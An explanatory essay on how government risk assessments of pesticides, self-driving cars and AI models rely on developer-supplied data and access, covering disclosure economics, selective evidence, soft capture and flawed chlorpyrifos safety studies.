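# Government risk assessments that depend on the regulated developers for data and expertise

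## What government risk assessments take from the companies they assess

A risk assessment is an official technical study of what harm a product can do, how likely the harm is and under what conditions. Governments do these studies before they approve a pesticide, while they watch self-driving cars on public roads and, more recently, when an AI company is about to release a new model. Officials seldom gather all the evidence themselves. Much of it comes from the developer, the company whose product they are judging. The developer has usually studied the product for years and holds the records, so it knows more about the product than the officials do. This gap, which economists call information asymmetry, leaves officials relying on a company that stands to gain from their answer.

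### Risk assessment and the decision that follows it

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a report by the US National Research Council, gives the standard account of how a risk assessment works. Congress asked for the study after bitter disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. The report divides risk assessment into four steps. Hazard identification determines whether a chemical causes a particular harm. Dose-response assessment relates the size of the exposure to the probability of the harm. Exposure assessment estimates how much of the chemical people are exposed to, before or after any controls. Risk characterisation describes the kind and size of the risk and how uncertain the estimate is.

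The European Union's general food law, *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), has nearly the same steps and distinguishes "hazard" from "risk", which people often use interchangeably. A hazard is something that could cause harm, while a risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. For example, a very toxic substance is a serious hazard but poses little risk if nobody ever comes into contact with it.

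These steps apply loosely to other products. For a self-driving car, the hazard might be a failure to detect pedestrians at night, and the exposure would be the number of miles the fleet drives in the dark. For an AI model, the hazard might be an ability to help someone attack a computer network, and the exposure would depend on who can use the model and how well its safeguards work. AI has no settled equivalent of the dose-response curve.

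Risk management follows the assessment. Officials and politicians weigh the findings against costs, engineering limits and public opinion, then decide on a ban, a restriction or an approval. Britain's Food Standards Agency describes a "clear separation" between the two stages. The National Research Council also wanted a clear distinction, but it advised against moving risk assessment into a separate organisation. Its committee thought this would make assessors slower to meet regulators' needs without adding to knowledge of the chemicals.

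The committee also admitted that the scientific stage involves choices of its own. Assessors often have to infer what the data don't show, for example by choosing a mathematical model to estimate effects at low doses from effects at high ones. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy" because they depend on how cautious the assessor is as well as on scientific judgment. A developer that supplies the data or proposes the method can therefore influence the outcome before any minister weighs costs against benefits.

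In some cases, a technical finding nearly decides whether a pesticide is approved. Mie and Rudén (2023) point out in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* that European pesticide law lists certain serious effects that normally rule out approval, however small the exposure. A single animal study that finds such an effect can therefore keep a company's product off the European market.

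### Four things a developer may supply

Test results are the most familiar contribution companies make. A pesticide company, for instance, may have a laboratory test whether its product harms the developing brain. The laboratory doses groups of female rats every day through pregnancy and lactation, then examines the offspring's brain tissue, movement, startle reflex, learning and memory. According to Mie and Rudén, the company typically commissions an outside laboratory to run the test, analyse and interpret the data and write the report, so officials receive an interpretation along with the data.

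Operating records come from the use of a product rather than from an experiment. For example, the operator of a self-driving car logs each disengagement, which is when the self-driving system switches off or a human test driver takes over. Outsiders see almost none of these events, so the log is often the only record of them.

A developer may also supply expert staff or text. A pesticide application contains the company's own summaries and assessments alongside the study reports, and officials have sometimes used this wording in their own documents, as the German authorities did when they assessed the weedkiller glyphosate for the European Union. Company experts can also help shape official methods. The committee that drew up the four steps for the National Research Council had a member from the chemical manufacturer American Cyanamid and one from the United Auto Workers union.

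Access to the product matters most for AI, because an unreleased model exists only on its developer's computers. Officials need the developer to give them access for a pre-deployment evaluation, which is testing by outsiders before public release. They may also need a version that the public will never get, because when a model refuses dangerous requests, testers learn little about what it could do if someone got past the refusals. According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the US government's testing centre models with safeguards reduced or removed.

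When a company gives officials access rather than a finished study, the officials do the testing themselves. They still depend on the company for the version they test, the time they have with it and the information they get about it.

### Three regimes

A company that wants European approval for a pesticide's active substance must by law submit a dossier of studies, summaries and assessments to support its application. National and European officials evaluate the dossier, and the European Commission then decides with the backing of a qualified majority of member states. The law does not require a brain-development study for every pesticide, but a company that has done one must include it or justify leaving it out. The company must also report new evidence of danger, even after approval. Mie and Rudén observe that companies control so much of this process that trust in their responsible conduct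 is built into the law. The same body of food law requires assessors to work, in the European Union's words, in an "independent, objective and transparent manner", although the applicant has paid for most of the evidence they assess.

California's testing rules for automated vehicles, which took effect in 2014, required companies to report collisions and to file a yearly account of their disengagements. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA relies far less on company reports when it assesses ordinary crash protection. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the agency puts crash-test dummies into cars, runs the cars into walls, analyses the data and shares the results with the public. These tests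 measure how a car body protects its passengers, but the agency needs operators' records to see how driving software behaves over millions of miles of traffic.

AI companies in the United States and Britain give governments access to their models by agreement. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI later that year) announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. A presidential order of June 2026 called for a further framework under which developers of models with advanced hacking abilities may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of early access, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others under voluntary agreements.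 Paul Sandle of Reuters reported in August 2026 that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would look at regulation if the voluntary system was no longer enough to protect the public.

Companies' legal obligations differ greatly across these regimes. A pesticide maker breaks a rule if it withholds a study, but an AI developer with a voluntary agreement may be legally free to decline to share a model. The testers must then work with whatever the company is willing to offer.

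### The case for making developers supply the evidence

Governments depend on developers partly as a deliberate policy, and for good reasons. Safety testing is expensive, and the company will collect the profits if the product reaches the market. If the state paid for every study, taxpayers would fund the safety testing of private products, including those that later fail. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues accept a version of this argument for AI. Because the companies stand to gain most from advanced models, one can argue that they should carry most of the cost of evaluating them. But the paper adds that a company has a conflict of interest when it designs, runs or interprets the test of its own product, which is equally true of pesticides. The cost argument therefore supports having companies pay for the tests, but not having them do the testing.

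Developers also know things that officials cannot easily find out. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what an AI developer could report to government: how it trains a model, where customers use it, the results of internal safety tests, accidents and near misses, and failures of its own controls. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, argue that the shortage of such information has already misled regulators, citing early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose "foundation" models. Their affiliation is a reason to read the proposal with some care, though it would have companies like Google DeepMind disclose more.

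A National Research Council committee thought the basic problem in risk assessment was that knowledge about the hazards was scarce and uncertain, and that the greatest improvements came from more and better data. An agency that refused company data on principle would often have less evidence to use. But the committee was writing about how much data there was and how agencies should organise their work, so its view doesn't show that data from an interested party are as good as data from anyone else.

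Protecting trade secrets is another reason for confidentiality. A rival could profit from a pesticide's test file or from the details of an unreleased AI model, and a developer that expects leaks will share less. The American order of June 2026 therefore makes early access subject to confidentiality and intellectual-property protection, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing commercially sensitive details of a model's development with government alone, and sharing information on risks and safeguards with outside experts and other participating developers as well. Secrecy means that fewer people can check the official conclusion. Trade secrecy is a stronger justification for withholding a formula or a model's design than for withholding the results of a safety test.

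Finally, officials do not have to accept a company's interpretation of its data. In the European pesticide procedure, they can depart from it at every step, and other governments and the public can comment on the draft assessment. These checks protect against a company misinterpreting its data, but they are much weaker against gaps in the data, because officials cannot question a study they do not know about.

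### Dependence, co-production, bias, capture and fraud

Critics of industry influence often conflate several conditions, including dependence and co-production. An assessment depends on a developer if officials could not have reached their conclusion, or could have done so only with great difficulty, without what the developer supplied. It is co-produced if government and developer make it jointly, through data, methods, text, staff or access. Co-production can involve little dependence, as when an agency with its own laboratory invites company scientists to help design a test it could have run alone.

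Bias is a systematic slant in the evidence or the conclusion. It may come from selective disclosure, in which the developer shows the assessor only some of its results, or from the funding effect, the tendency of studies to reach conclusions that suit whoever paid for them. Neither requires anyone to lie. A scientist can choose an insensitive test out of habit, and a company can leave out a study that it sincerely thinks is irrelevant.

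Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribes, because officials who get their facts, their methods and much of their daily conversation from companies may come to see problems as the companies do. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the American AI testing centre's own public description, presents it as both the industry's main point of contact in government and the leader of evaluations of the industry's products. ABC News reports that the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its reports. Critics fear that officials could soften its findings to please the industry. These are good grounds for watching the centre closely, but they do not establish capture, which would require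 evidence that its findings or priorities had shifted in the companies' favour.

Fraud is deliberate deception, such as inventing results or knowingly hiding a study the law requires a company to hand over. Because fraud requires intent, it is the hardest of these charges to prove from documents alone.

### Whether the source of the evidence changed the conclusion

The most useful question about any particular assessment is whether its conclusion would have been different if the evidence had come from another source, such as a study by an independent laboratory, a fuller file in another country or a test with better access to the product. If so, the government's dependence on the company affected the result, even if everybody acted in good faith. Dependence that did not change the result may still be unhealthy.

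Mie and Rudén came close to running this test. They took 35 studies of effects on brain development that pesticide companies had sent to the US Environmental Protection Agency and checked whether European authorities had also received them. Nine, or 26 per cent, had never reached Europe. For seven of the nine, Mie and Rudén identified an actual or potential effect on regulation. Where the effect was only potential, nobody can be certain what European officials would have decided. The method probably understates the problem, because it could not detect studies that a company showed to neither government.

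Roche, the maker of the influenza drug Tamiflu, kept some clinical trial data from independent reviewers for several years. When the reviewers added those data to their analysis, the evidence no longer supported the belief that the drug reduced serious complications. This case concerns a drug's benefit rather than its risk.

The test should not be applied to one missing study at a time. When the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee examined the insecticide pymetrozine, it found a range of minor developmental effects across three studies. Each effect alone would probably not have led to a hazard classification, but the committee concluded that together they demonstrated a potential to harm development. A company that left out one of the three studies could have said truthfully that it contained nothing alarming.

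People can apply the test only to the extent that they have something to compare with the developer's evidence. Pesticide researchers can compare one government's files with another's. For self-driving cars, police reports and insurance claims give a partial check on what operators record. Almost no comparison is available for an unreleased AI model, because outsiders have no copy, and those who test the public version later will face safeguards that the developer removed for the government. Without a comparison, an assessor can only infer what the missing evidence probably contained from what the developer chose to show and its motives for showing it. Economists have built formal models of this inference.

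## What an assessor can infer from evidence that an interested company selects

The earliest of these models are optimistic. In 1981 two economists showed that, under certain conditions, a company with bad results would end up revealing them even if no law required it. Economists call this argument unravelling, because the company's reasons for staying silent disappear one step at a time.

### Why silence can give a company away

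*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the idea with boxes of apples. A seller knows how many apples are in a closed box, but the buyer can see only that the box has room for 100. The seller may say as little as it likes but cannot lie, because the buyer can count the apples later and demand the money back. Suppose the seller says the box holds at least six. If it held seven, the seller could have said "at least seven" and charged more, so the buyer concludes that there are exactly six.

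Buyers assume that a seller who doesn't say how many apples are in the box has none. A seller with a full box of 100 will disclose it, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has at most 99. A seller with 99 then gains by speaking up too, then a seller with 98, and so on, until only a seller with an empty box has no reason to speak. The same reasoning applies to pesticide companies that each hold one safety study. Companies with spotless results submit them, which lowers the assessor's opinion of those that stay silent. The company with the mildest bad result then does better by submitting it than by letting the assessor assume something worse.

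Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, turns this into what he calls a persuasion game, and he gives a regulated firm and its regulator as one example. The interested party holds several pieces of data. It can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Write θ for the quality of the product, x for all the company's data and r(x) for what it chooses to report. The company could always hand over everything, so it will choose a vaguer report only if the regulator then thinks at least as well of the product:

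E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x], whatever the data x turn out to be.

However, a regulator who understands the company's strategy will not be too optimistic on average. Averaged over all the data the company might have had, both sides of the inequality equal the regulator's expectation before any report arrived. If concealment improved the regulator's opinion in some cases, it would have to worsen it in others, which the inequality rules out. The two sides must therefore be equal in every case, so the company gains nothing by concealment and the regulator ends up with the opinion that the full data would have produced.

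Grossman concluded from this that a law compelling disclosure is unnecessary if disclosure costs nothing and the law already punishes lying. But he told readers to treat the conclusion with "extreme caution", because the result fails once disclosure has a cost. The nine brain-development studies that reached American officials but not European ones suggest that unravelling does not work well in practice. If it did, the European duty to submit every relevant pesticide study would be redundant.

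### What one null study is worth

A numerical example shows how much depends on knowing what a company left out. Suppose that, before any testing, an assessor puts the chance that a product is harmful at 20%. A study of a harmful product detects the harm 60% of the time, and a study of a harmless product raises a false alarm 5% of the time. A null study, meaning one that finds no harm, therefore turns up 40% of the time for harmful products and 95% of the time for harmless ones. Bayes' rule combines these numbers:

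chance of harm after the evidence = (0.2 × A) / (0.2 × A + 0.8 × B)

Here A is the probability of seeing this evidence if the product is harmful, and B is the probability if it is harmless. If the company runs one study and would have reported any result, a null result puts the probability that the product is harmful at 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.76), or about 9.5%, roughly half the assessor's earlier estimate.

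Now suppose that the company runs three independent studies and shows the assessor one null result whenever it has one. The assessor sees the same document as before but learns only that at least one of the three studies came out null. The probability of that is 1 − 0.6³, or 0.784, for a harmful product and 1 − 0.05³, or almost 1, for a harmless one. With a 20% prior probability of harm, the assessor should now put the probability that the product is harmful at 0.1568 / (0.1568 + 0.7999), or about 16.4%. The assessor learns little from the null result because more than three-quarters of harmful products would produce at least one under this procedure.

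| What the company did | Results shown | A (if harmful) | B (if harmless) | Chance of harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran one study and reported it regardless | One null | 0.400 | 0.950 | 9.5% |
| Ran three and showed one null if it had one | One null | 0.784 | 0.9999 | 16.4% |
| Ran three and reported all of them | Three nulls | 0.064 | 0.857 | 1.8% |
| Ran three and reported all of them | Two nulls, one alarm | 0.288 | 0.135 | 34.7% |
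| Ran three and reported all of them | One null, two alarms | 0.432 | 0.007 | 93.8% |

An assessor who approves products only when the chance of harm is below 10% would approve after an honestly reported null result but refuse after a selected one. If the assessor took the selected result at face value, they would approve a product that should have been refused. If the company had run ten studies and shown only one null result, the chance of harm would be 19.9%, almost the same as before the evidence was shown.

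The 16.4% figure assumes that the company submits only one null study however many it has, perhaps because the application form asks for one. If it could just as easily submit all three studies, and the assessor knows this, unravelling occurs. A company with three null studies would submit them all, bringing the estimate down to 1.8%. A company that submitted only two would reveal that its third study had raised an alarm. A company that submitted one would reveal two alarms, and the assessor should then put the chance of harm at 93.8%. The same null study can be mildly reassuring or strong evidence of harm, depending on what the assessor knows about how the company chose it.

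### What stops the unravelling

Unravelling happens only if the assessor knows that the company has something to report. Grossman assumes that buyers know the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he acknowledges is an extreme form of verification. He suggests a model in which nobody can verify how many pieces of data the seller holds, but does not develop it.

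The example shows how much this assumption matters. If the assessor knows that the company ran one study and the company submits nothing, the study must have raised an alarm, and the chance of harm rises from 20% to 75%. If there is only an even chance that the company ran a study, its silence raises the chance of harm only to 27.6%, because a company with no study would also submit nothing. Similarly, when European officials receive no brain-development study for a pesticide, the company may never have run one, since the law does not always require it.

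Sometimes the assessor does not know what to ask for. Grossman concedes that a disclosure law seems useful when there are so many different possible defects that a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". His example is a house, whose seller would find it tedious to certify that every pipe and beam is sound and much easier to name the known faults. A newly developed product with unfamiliar hazards is more like the house than the box of apples.

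Unravelling also fails if the assessor cannot verify what the company says. A buyer can count apples, but a patient cannot check a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, because understanding the evidence might require medical training. A safety study is only partly verifiable. An inspector can check whether the laboratory recorded its measurements properly, but will find it harder to establish whether anyone abandoned an earlier run with less favourable results. The inspector may also work for the company. A well-known experiment in Gujarat tried to change this arrangement for factory auditors.

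Evidence that a company could falsify can still be useful. Sanchirico, in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, models a legal system in which the cost of producing evidence depends on how the party has behaved. Requiring such evidence can deter misconduct by making it expensive, even though a determined party could fake the evidence. Sanchirico notes that finding the truth plays no direct part in this, so an assessor who wants to know whether a chemical is toxic needs more than evidence that deters misconduct.

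Grossman's remedy for claims that nobody can verify is a warranty. A seller of unreliable cars cannot afford to promise free repairs, so a full warranty can take the place of information about quality. This works only if both sides can observe a failure and trace it to the product, as they can with a broken gearbox. Warranties are therefore least helpful for the slow, diffuse harms that risk assessments often deal with, such as a slight loss of learning ability in children exposed to a pesticide years earlier.

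Finally, the assessor must be able to act on what it infers from a company's silence. Grossman's buyer can offer less money, but a regulator may have to justify a refusal in court, where a missing study may not count as evidence of harm. Officials who test AI models under a voluntary agreement may have no power to delay a release, in which case the developer loses little by withholding an unfavourable result, even if the officials correctly infer why it is missing.

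### Whether opponents can bring out the truth

If an assessor's scepticism is not enough, an obvious remedy is to hear from somebody with the opposite interest. Courts do this, and pesticide regulators invite public comments partly for this reason. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined when such competition helps. They kept the assumption that the parties provide verifiable information, and varied what the decision-maker knows.

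A decision-maker who understands the relevant variables, knows what each party wants and reasons strategically may not need competition between the parties. The sceptical buyer in the unravelling argument is such a decision-maker, and can extract the truth from a single seller. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally sufficient if the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed. For example, two companies that both want lax rules can conceal the same information. Competition helps much more when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because the decision-maker then needs less prior knowledge and sophistication.

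Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the central condition in *Competition in Persuasion*: the truth comes out if, whatever it is, some party wants it known. But opposed interests do little to prevent concealment unless the company's opponents can run their own tests. A pesticide maker will publicise good results and an environmental group will publicise bad ones, but the group must first have the bad results.

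Gentzkow and Kamenica also show that competition between companies can reduce disclosure. In their example, two drug companies each sell a product that has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if they think a drug is more likely than not to work. Each company decides whether to reveal how well its own drug works. Each sells to 34% of patients if both reveal and 25% if neither does. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Both therefore stay silent, although both would earn more if they could agree to reveal.

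If each company can also reveal the truth about its rival's drug, each gains by exposing the other, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium. Access to the product therefore matters in risk assessment. Competitors and academic laboratories can buy and test a pesticide once it is on sale. Rival developers cannot test an unreleased AI model, so a government that relied on them to expose each other's models before release would probably learn little.

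### When a company chooses the sample or stops testing

A company can hide a finished study, or it can choose which measurements go into the study. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, model a researcher who wants approval, privately observes *k* results and reports only the best *n*. The evaluator knows this and adjusts for it. Milgrom had already shown that a seller in this position would report the most favourable items if the buyer could take in only a limited number. Di Tillio and colleagues asked whether the evaluator learns more or less from the chosen results than from the same number picked at random.

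They found that the answer depends on the shape of the noise in the data. Suppose that each result equals the true effect plus noise that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The best of three results will be about 0.85 too high on average, and an evaluator who knows that the company had three can subtract the 0.85. The corrected result is more informative than a single result picked at random, because its standard deviation is about 0.75 instead of 1.

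With some other kinds of noise, selection makes the reported result less informative. If the noise follows an exponential distribution, very high results are more common, so the best of three is often an outlier. Its spread is about 1.17, which is larger than that of a random result. The Gumbel distribution lies between these cases. Selection shifts its results upward without changing their spread, so an evaluator who knows *k* neither gains nor loses. In general, the effect depends on the ratio f/F, where f is the probability density of the noise at a given level and F is the probability that the noise is no higher than that level. Selection helps the evaluator if the logarithm of this ratio is concave, as it is for normal noise, and hurts if the logarithm is convex and the noise has no upper limit.

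An evaluator still learns more from full disclosure than from cherry-picked results. Di Tillio and colleagues compare the best result with one random result, but an evaluator who received all three normally distributed results could average them and reduce the spread to 0.58. Their result also does not apply to the three-study example, where each study can only come out null or alarming. When studies produce measurements, the size of the best one helps the evaluator estimate the true effect. A report of at least one null study gives no such size, and most harmful products would produce one.

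The evaluator must also know how many results, *k*, the company had to choose from. With Gumbel noise, any uncertainty about *k* leaves the evaluator strictly worse off. With normal noise, an evaluator who thinks the company was equally likely to have had one result or two can still do better than with a random result, provided the evaluator does not initially lean too strongly towards approval. Uncertainty about *k* is therefore a greater risk for a regulator that approves most applications than for one that refuses by default.

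Real evaluators may not adjust as well as the ones in the model. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment that tested an earlier version of the theory. Participants playing researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory predicts, but those playing evaluators departed significantly from its predictions, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate. This was one experiment on a simple game, and professional toxicologists may do better than its participants, but it is a reason not to rely on scepticism alone.

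Di Tillio and colleagues also describe a case in which an evaluator would choose to let a company select its evidence. Without any evidence, the evaluator is undecided and would approve half the time. Honest testing would leave the company's chance of approval at one half, so the company has no reason to pay for a study. If it may pick the better of two results, its chance rises above one half and testing becomes worthwhile, which gives the evaluator some evidence instead of none. The argument applies only if the company has a fair chance of approval without evidence. Where the law bars any pesticide that lacks a dossier, the company has to pay for studies anyway, so the regulator has no such reason to tolerate cherry-picking.

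A company may also decide when to stop testing. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an "informer" who pays for research step by step and shares the results to win an evaluator's approval. If the evaluator sees every result, the Bayesian calculation remains valid even when the company stops at a favourable moment. But the company stops once the evidence is just good enough for approval, when an evaluator who cared only about safety might want more. Henry and Ottaviani apply the model to drug approval and conclude that giving the informer authority over the decision is socially optimal when research is sufficiently costly. But their measure of social benefit adds the informer's payoff to the evaluator's, so a regulator who gives no weight to company profits need not accept this conclusion.

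### Soft capture

All the assessors in these models want to learn the truth and will use any information that helps. In *A theory of soft capture*, Agrell and Gautier (2010) consider a regulator that finds it easier not to seek the truth. In their model, a government wants to know whether a firm's production costs are high or low, since this determines how much it should pay the firm. A regulator can investigate at a cost and produce a report that is right with a certain probability. The firm knows its own costs and can give the regulator a ready-made report that is free but less accurate.

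The government can see that the regulator has delivered a report, but not who produced it or how accurate it is. It therefore pays the regulator enough to cover an investigation whenever a report arrives. The regulator can pass on the firm's report and save the cost of investigating. An efficient firm also gains, because it keeps more profit when the government knows less about its low costs. In this arrangement, which Agrell and Gautier call "soft capture", neither side has to bribe or threaten the other, or even make an agreement.

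The government can respond in three ways: do without a regulator, pay the regulator according to how well the final decision turns out, or accept the firm's report and give it less weight. Paying by results becomes very expensive when the two reports are similar in quality, because good results are then weak evidence that the regulator did any work. Leaving aside what it would take to outbid a bribe, the expected payment is the cost of the investigation divided by the difference in accuracy. If the regulator's report would be right 90% of the time and the firm's 60%, the expected payment is about 3.3 times the cost of the investigation. If the firm's report would be right 80% of the time, the payment rises to ten times the cost. A government may therefore sensibly tolerate soft capture when the firm's information is good and not much worse than the regulator's own.

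Government experts are valuable even in years when officials rely entirely on company reports, although a finance ministry might think the experts are idle. In the model, the firm provides a report only because the regulator could otherwise investigate. The firm also provides better information when the regulator is more capable, because a poor report would no longer be enough to prevent an investigation.

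Agrell and Gautier give several real cases, including the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work. Between 1971 and 2004, the number of workers it covered rose from 58 million to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. OSHA came to rely on standards written by trade associations. For its 1974 rule on vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, it used industry consultants' estimate that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. In European electricity regulation, the network operators' association began work on a common technical code in July 2009, about 20 months before the planned opening of the agency responsible for it.

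These cases illustrate the theory but do not test it. Companies may have found cheaper ways to comply with the vinyl chloride rule once they had to, which an honest forecast could have missed. The model also concerns production costs and treats the firm's report as less accurate rather than slanted in a particular direction. A government can correct for inaccuracy if it knows how inaccurate the report is, but correcting for a slant of unknown size is much harder, as the work on sample selection shows. The model may therefore make soft capture look more tolerable than it is for safety assessments.

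### Shared assumptions, professional ties and limited time

Most of these models treat a study's error rates as known, and the three-study example treats its errors as independent. In practice, the company and the assessor may both trust a test that misses certain harms. Suppose the standard test cannot detect the harm in 30% of harmful products and detects it six times in seven in the rest. One study still catches 60% of harmful products, but repeating the test will not help if it cannot detect a particular product's harm. After three disclosed null results, the chance of harm is therefore 8.1%, rather than the 1.8% calculated with independent errors. The company has hidden nothing, so revealing the mistake would take a different kind of test rather than more disclosure.

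These models also largely leave out professional ties. Their assessors may be lazy or naive, but years of working alongside company scientists do not change what they consider a serious harm. Tai does model such a change in *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, where contact with industry shifts an official's preferences. Some of that contact only wins the official over, while some also produces information that improves the rules. Companies may produce more of this information because they hope to gain influence, so isolating officials completely could leave them less well informed.

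The prospect of a future job is another tie between officials and companies. DeChiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a firm can only promise informally to reward a friendly official, who may doubt the promise. The firm can therefore benefit from rewarding a compliant official publicly. Agrell and Gautier thought the evidence for this "revolving door" was weak, and cited research finding that only a small fraction of regulatory staff seek or obtain jobs in the industry they regulate. Officials and company scientists who never change employer may still share training, conferences and professional standards.

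Disclosure is less useful when agency staff have too little time to review it. Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no party can drown out another's information with useless messages. Grossman warned that companies afraid of lawsuits might disclose so much irrelevant material that readers could no longer judge the product. An agency with a 10,000-page dossier and two toxicologists is much like Milgrom's buyer who can take in only a few items, except that the company may influence which items the agency reads by what it puts in the summary. Three disclosed null results justify the 1.8% estimate only if somebody has had time to check that all three studies were sound.

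## Safety studies run and submitted by pesticide and chemical companies

When the European Union re-evaluated chlorpyrifos, an insecticide sold around the world, the manufacturer submitted 100 unpublished studies. *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides* (Mie, Rudén and Grandjean, 2018) says these probably ran to tens of thousands of pages. The official assessment report on the weedkiller glyphosate ran to about 11,000 pages, according to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Reviewers cannot repeat the experiments in files this large and have little time to recheck the raw numbers, so their assessment depends heavily on decisions the company and its laboratory made before submitting the studies.

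### From the laboratory to the European Commission

Some companies run their own tests instead of hiring an outside laboratory. Bayer, for instance, tested several pesticides for effects on brain development at its laboratory in Stilwell, Kansas. In such tests, the laboratory gives groups of animals different doses to find the highest dose that causes no harmful effect, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). Regulators divide this dose by a safety factor, commonly 100, to get the acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk.

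If the NOAEL is 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the acceptable intake is 0.2 milligrams per kilogram. If a reviewer decides that 20 milligrams harmed the animals, and the next lower dose was 5, the limit falls to 0.05 milligrams. The limit for people therefore changes in direct proportion to the NOAEL, which depends on a judgment about what counts as harm in a rat.

The company, or a group of companies selling the same substance, sends its dossier to the authorities of one member state, known as the rapporteur. According to the European Ombudsman, the rapporteur checks that the application is admissible and then submits a draft assessment report to EFSA. A second member state helps with the evaluation. EFSA invites comments from the public, the applicants and other governments, holds a meeting of experts, and publishes its conclusion with a record of the discussion. The company's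 wording can pass unchanged through several of these stages.

A committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) separately evaluates whether the substance needs a hazard classification, such as "toxic to reproduction". The committee works from the same assessment report, so a study missing from the dossier will probably be missing from ECHA's evaluation too. The Commission then decides on the active substance with the support of member states, and national authorities decide which products containing it may go on sale.

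Mie and Rudén (2022) write in *What you don't know can still hurt you* that first approvals generally last 10 years and renewals typically 15. Companies seldom repeat old studies for a renewal. In a later paper, Mie and Rudén counted 318 approved substances, excluding microorganisms and low-risk substances, and found that only four had first been approved in the previous five years. European decisions will therefore depend mainly on older studies for a long time, and on any poor choices companies made in those studies decades ago.

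### Choices that can hide an effect

Official test guidelines fix much of a study's design but leave some choices, such as the animal strain, to the company and its laboratory. Earlier studies of the fungicide fenamidone had pointed to effects on brain weight in Sprague Dawley rats, so the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Bayer for a brain-development study in that strain. Bayer submitted one in Wistar rats, and the EPA asked it to repeat part of the work. Bayer may have had an innocent reason for using Wistar rats, but the study could not settle whether fenamidone affects brain development in Sprague Dawley rats.

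In 1972 Frederick Coulston and colleagues at Albany Medical College reported to Dow Chemical on an experiment in which prisoners had taken chlorpyrifos, an insecticide Dow made. Dow's statisticians analysed the results, and the report gave a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) of 0.03 milligrams per kilogram a day. Lianne Sheppard and two colleagues reanalysed the data in 2020 and found that the original method, properly applied, would have given a NOAEL of 0.014 milligrams. They also found that methods available from 1982 showed an effect even at that dose, the lowest in the study. The EPA relied on the original figure through much of the 1980s and 1990s, when it allowed household uses of chlorpyrifos that it later cancelled.

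In a 1997–98 study, a contract laboratory gave pregnant rats 0.3, 1 or 5 milligrams of chlorpyrifos per kilogram a day and reported no effect on the offspring's brains at the two lower doses. At the highest dose the young rats had smaller brains, but the mothers were also ill, and the laboratory attributed the difference to poor nutrition. To support this, it averaged the changes across brain regions and showed that the average was similar to the change in brain weight, although an average can hide damage to a single region. EPA reviewers called the calculation an "inappropriate and inconclusive manipulation of the data" but apparently never asked for a correction.

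Mie and colleagues obtained the full report through freedom-of-information law and compared the height of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, with each animal's brain weight. On this measure, which the laboratory had not reported, the cerebellum was 8–11% smaller than in untreated pups at both of the lower doses and in both sexes. The reanalysis has its own weaknesses, since each group contained only six animals of each sex, and the researchers focused on the cerebellum after the published summary had suggested an effect there. When nine brain regions are examined, one may differ by chance. But chance is a poor explanation for a similar reduction at two doses and in both sexes, and the finding would at least have justified another study in 1999.

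The laboratory also used an unusually strict statistical test. Scientists commonly call a difference significant if it would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, but for most of the report the laboratory used 2% and gave no reason. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, which favours the company in a safety study. If a true effect is twice as large as its standard error, a two-sided test detects it about 52% of the time with the 5% threshold and about 37% of the time with the 2% threshold.

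Two other features made the study less sensitive. The laboratory had to show that it could detect the effects of a substance known to damage the developing brain. It chose lead nitrate but found no effect on the animals' behaviour, which casts doubt on its failure to find behavioural effects of chlorpyrifos. The doses were also poorly timed. Rats' brains grow fastest after birth and human brains before birth, so the newborn pups needed a steady dose to imitate exposure in the womb. But they received the insecticide only through their mothers' milk, and the level in their blood fell substantially.

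In 2015 another laboratory tested a close chemical relative, chlorpyrifos-methyl, for the same company. Its report should have contained 80 measurements of cerebellum height, but 40 were missing, and the laboratory gave reasons for only 16 of them. The laboratory said the missing measurements for adult females did not affect the interpretation of the study. That may be true, but the missing data were for the brain region where the earlier raw data had suggested damage.

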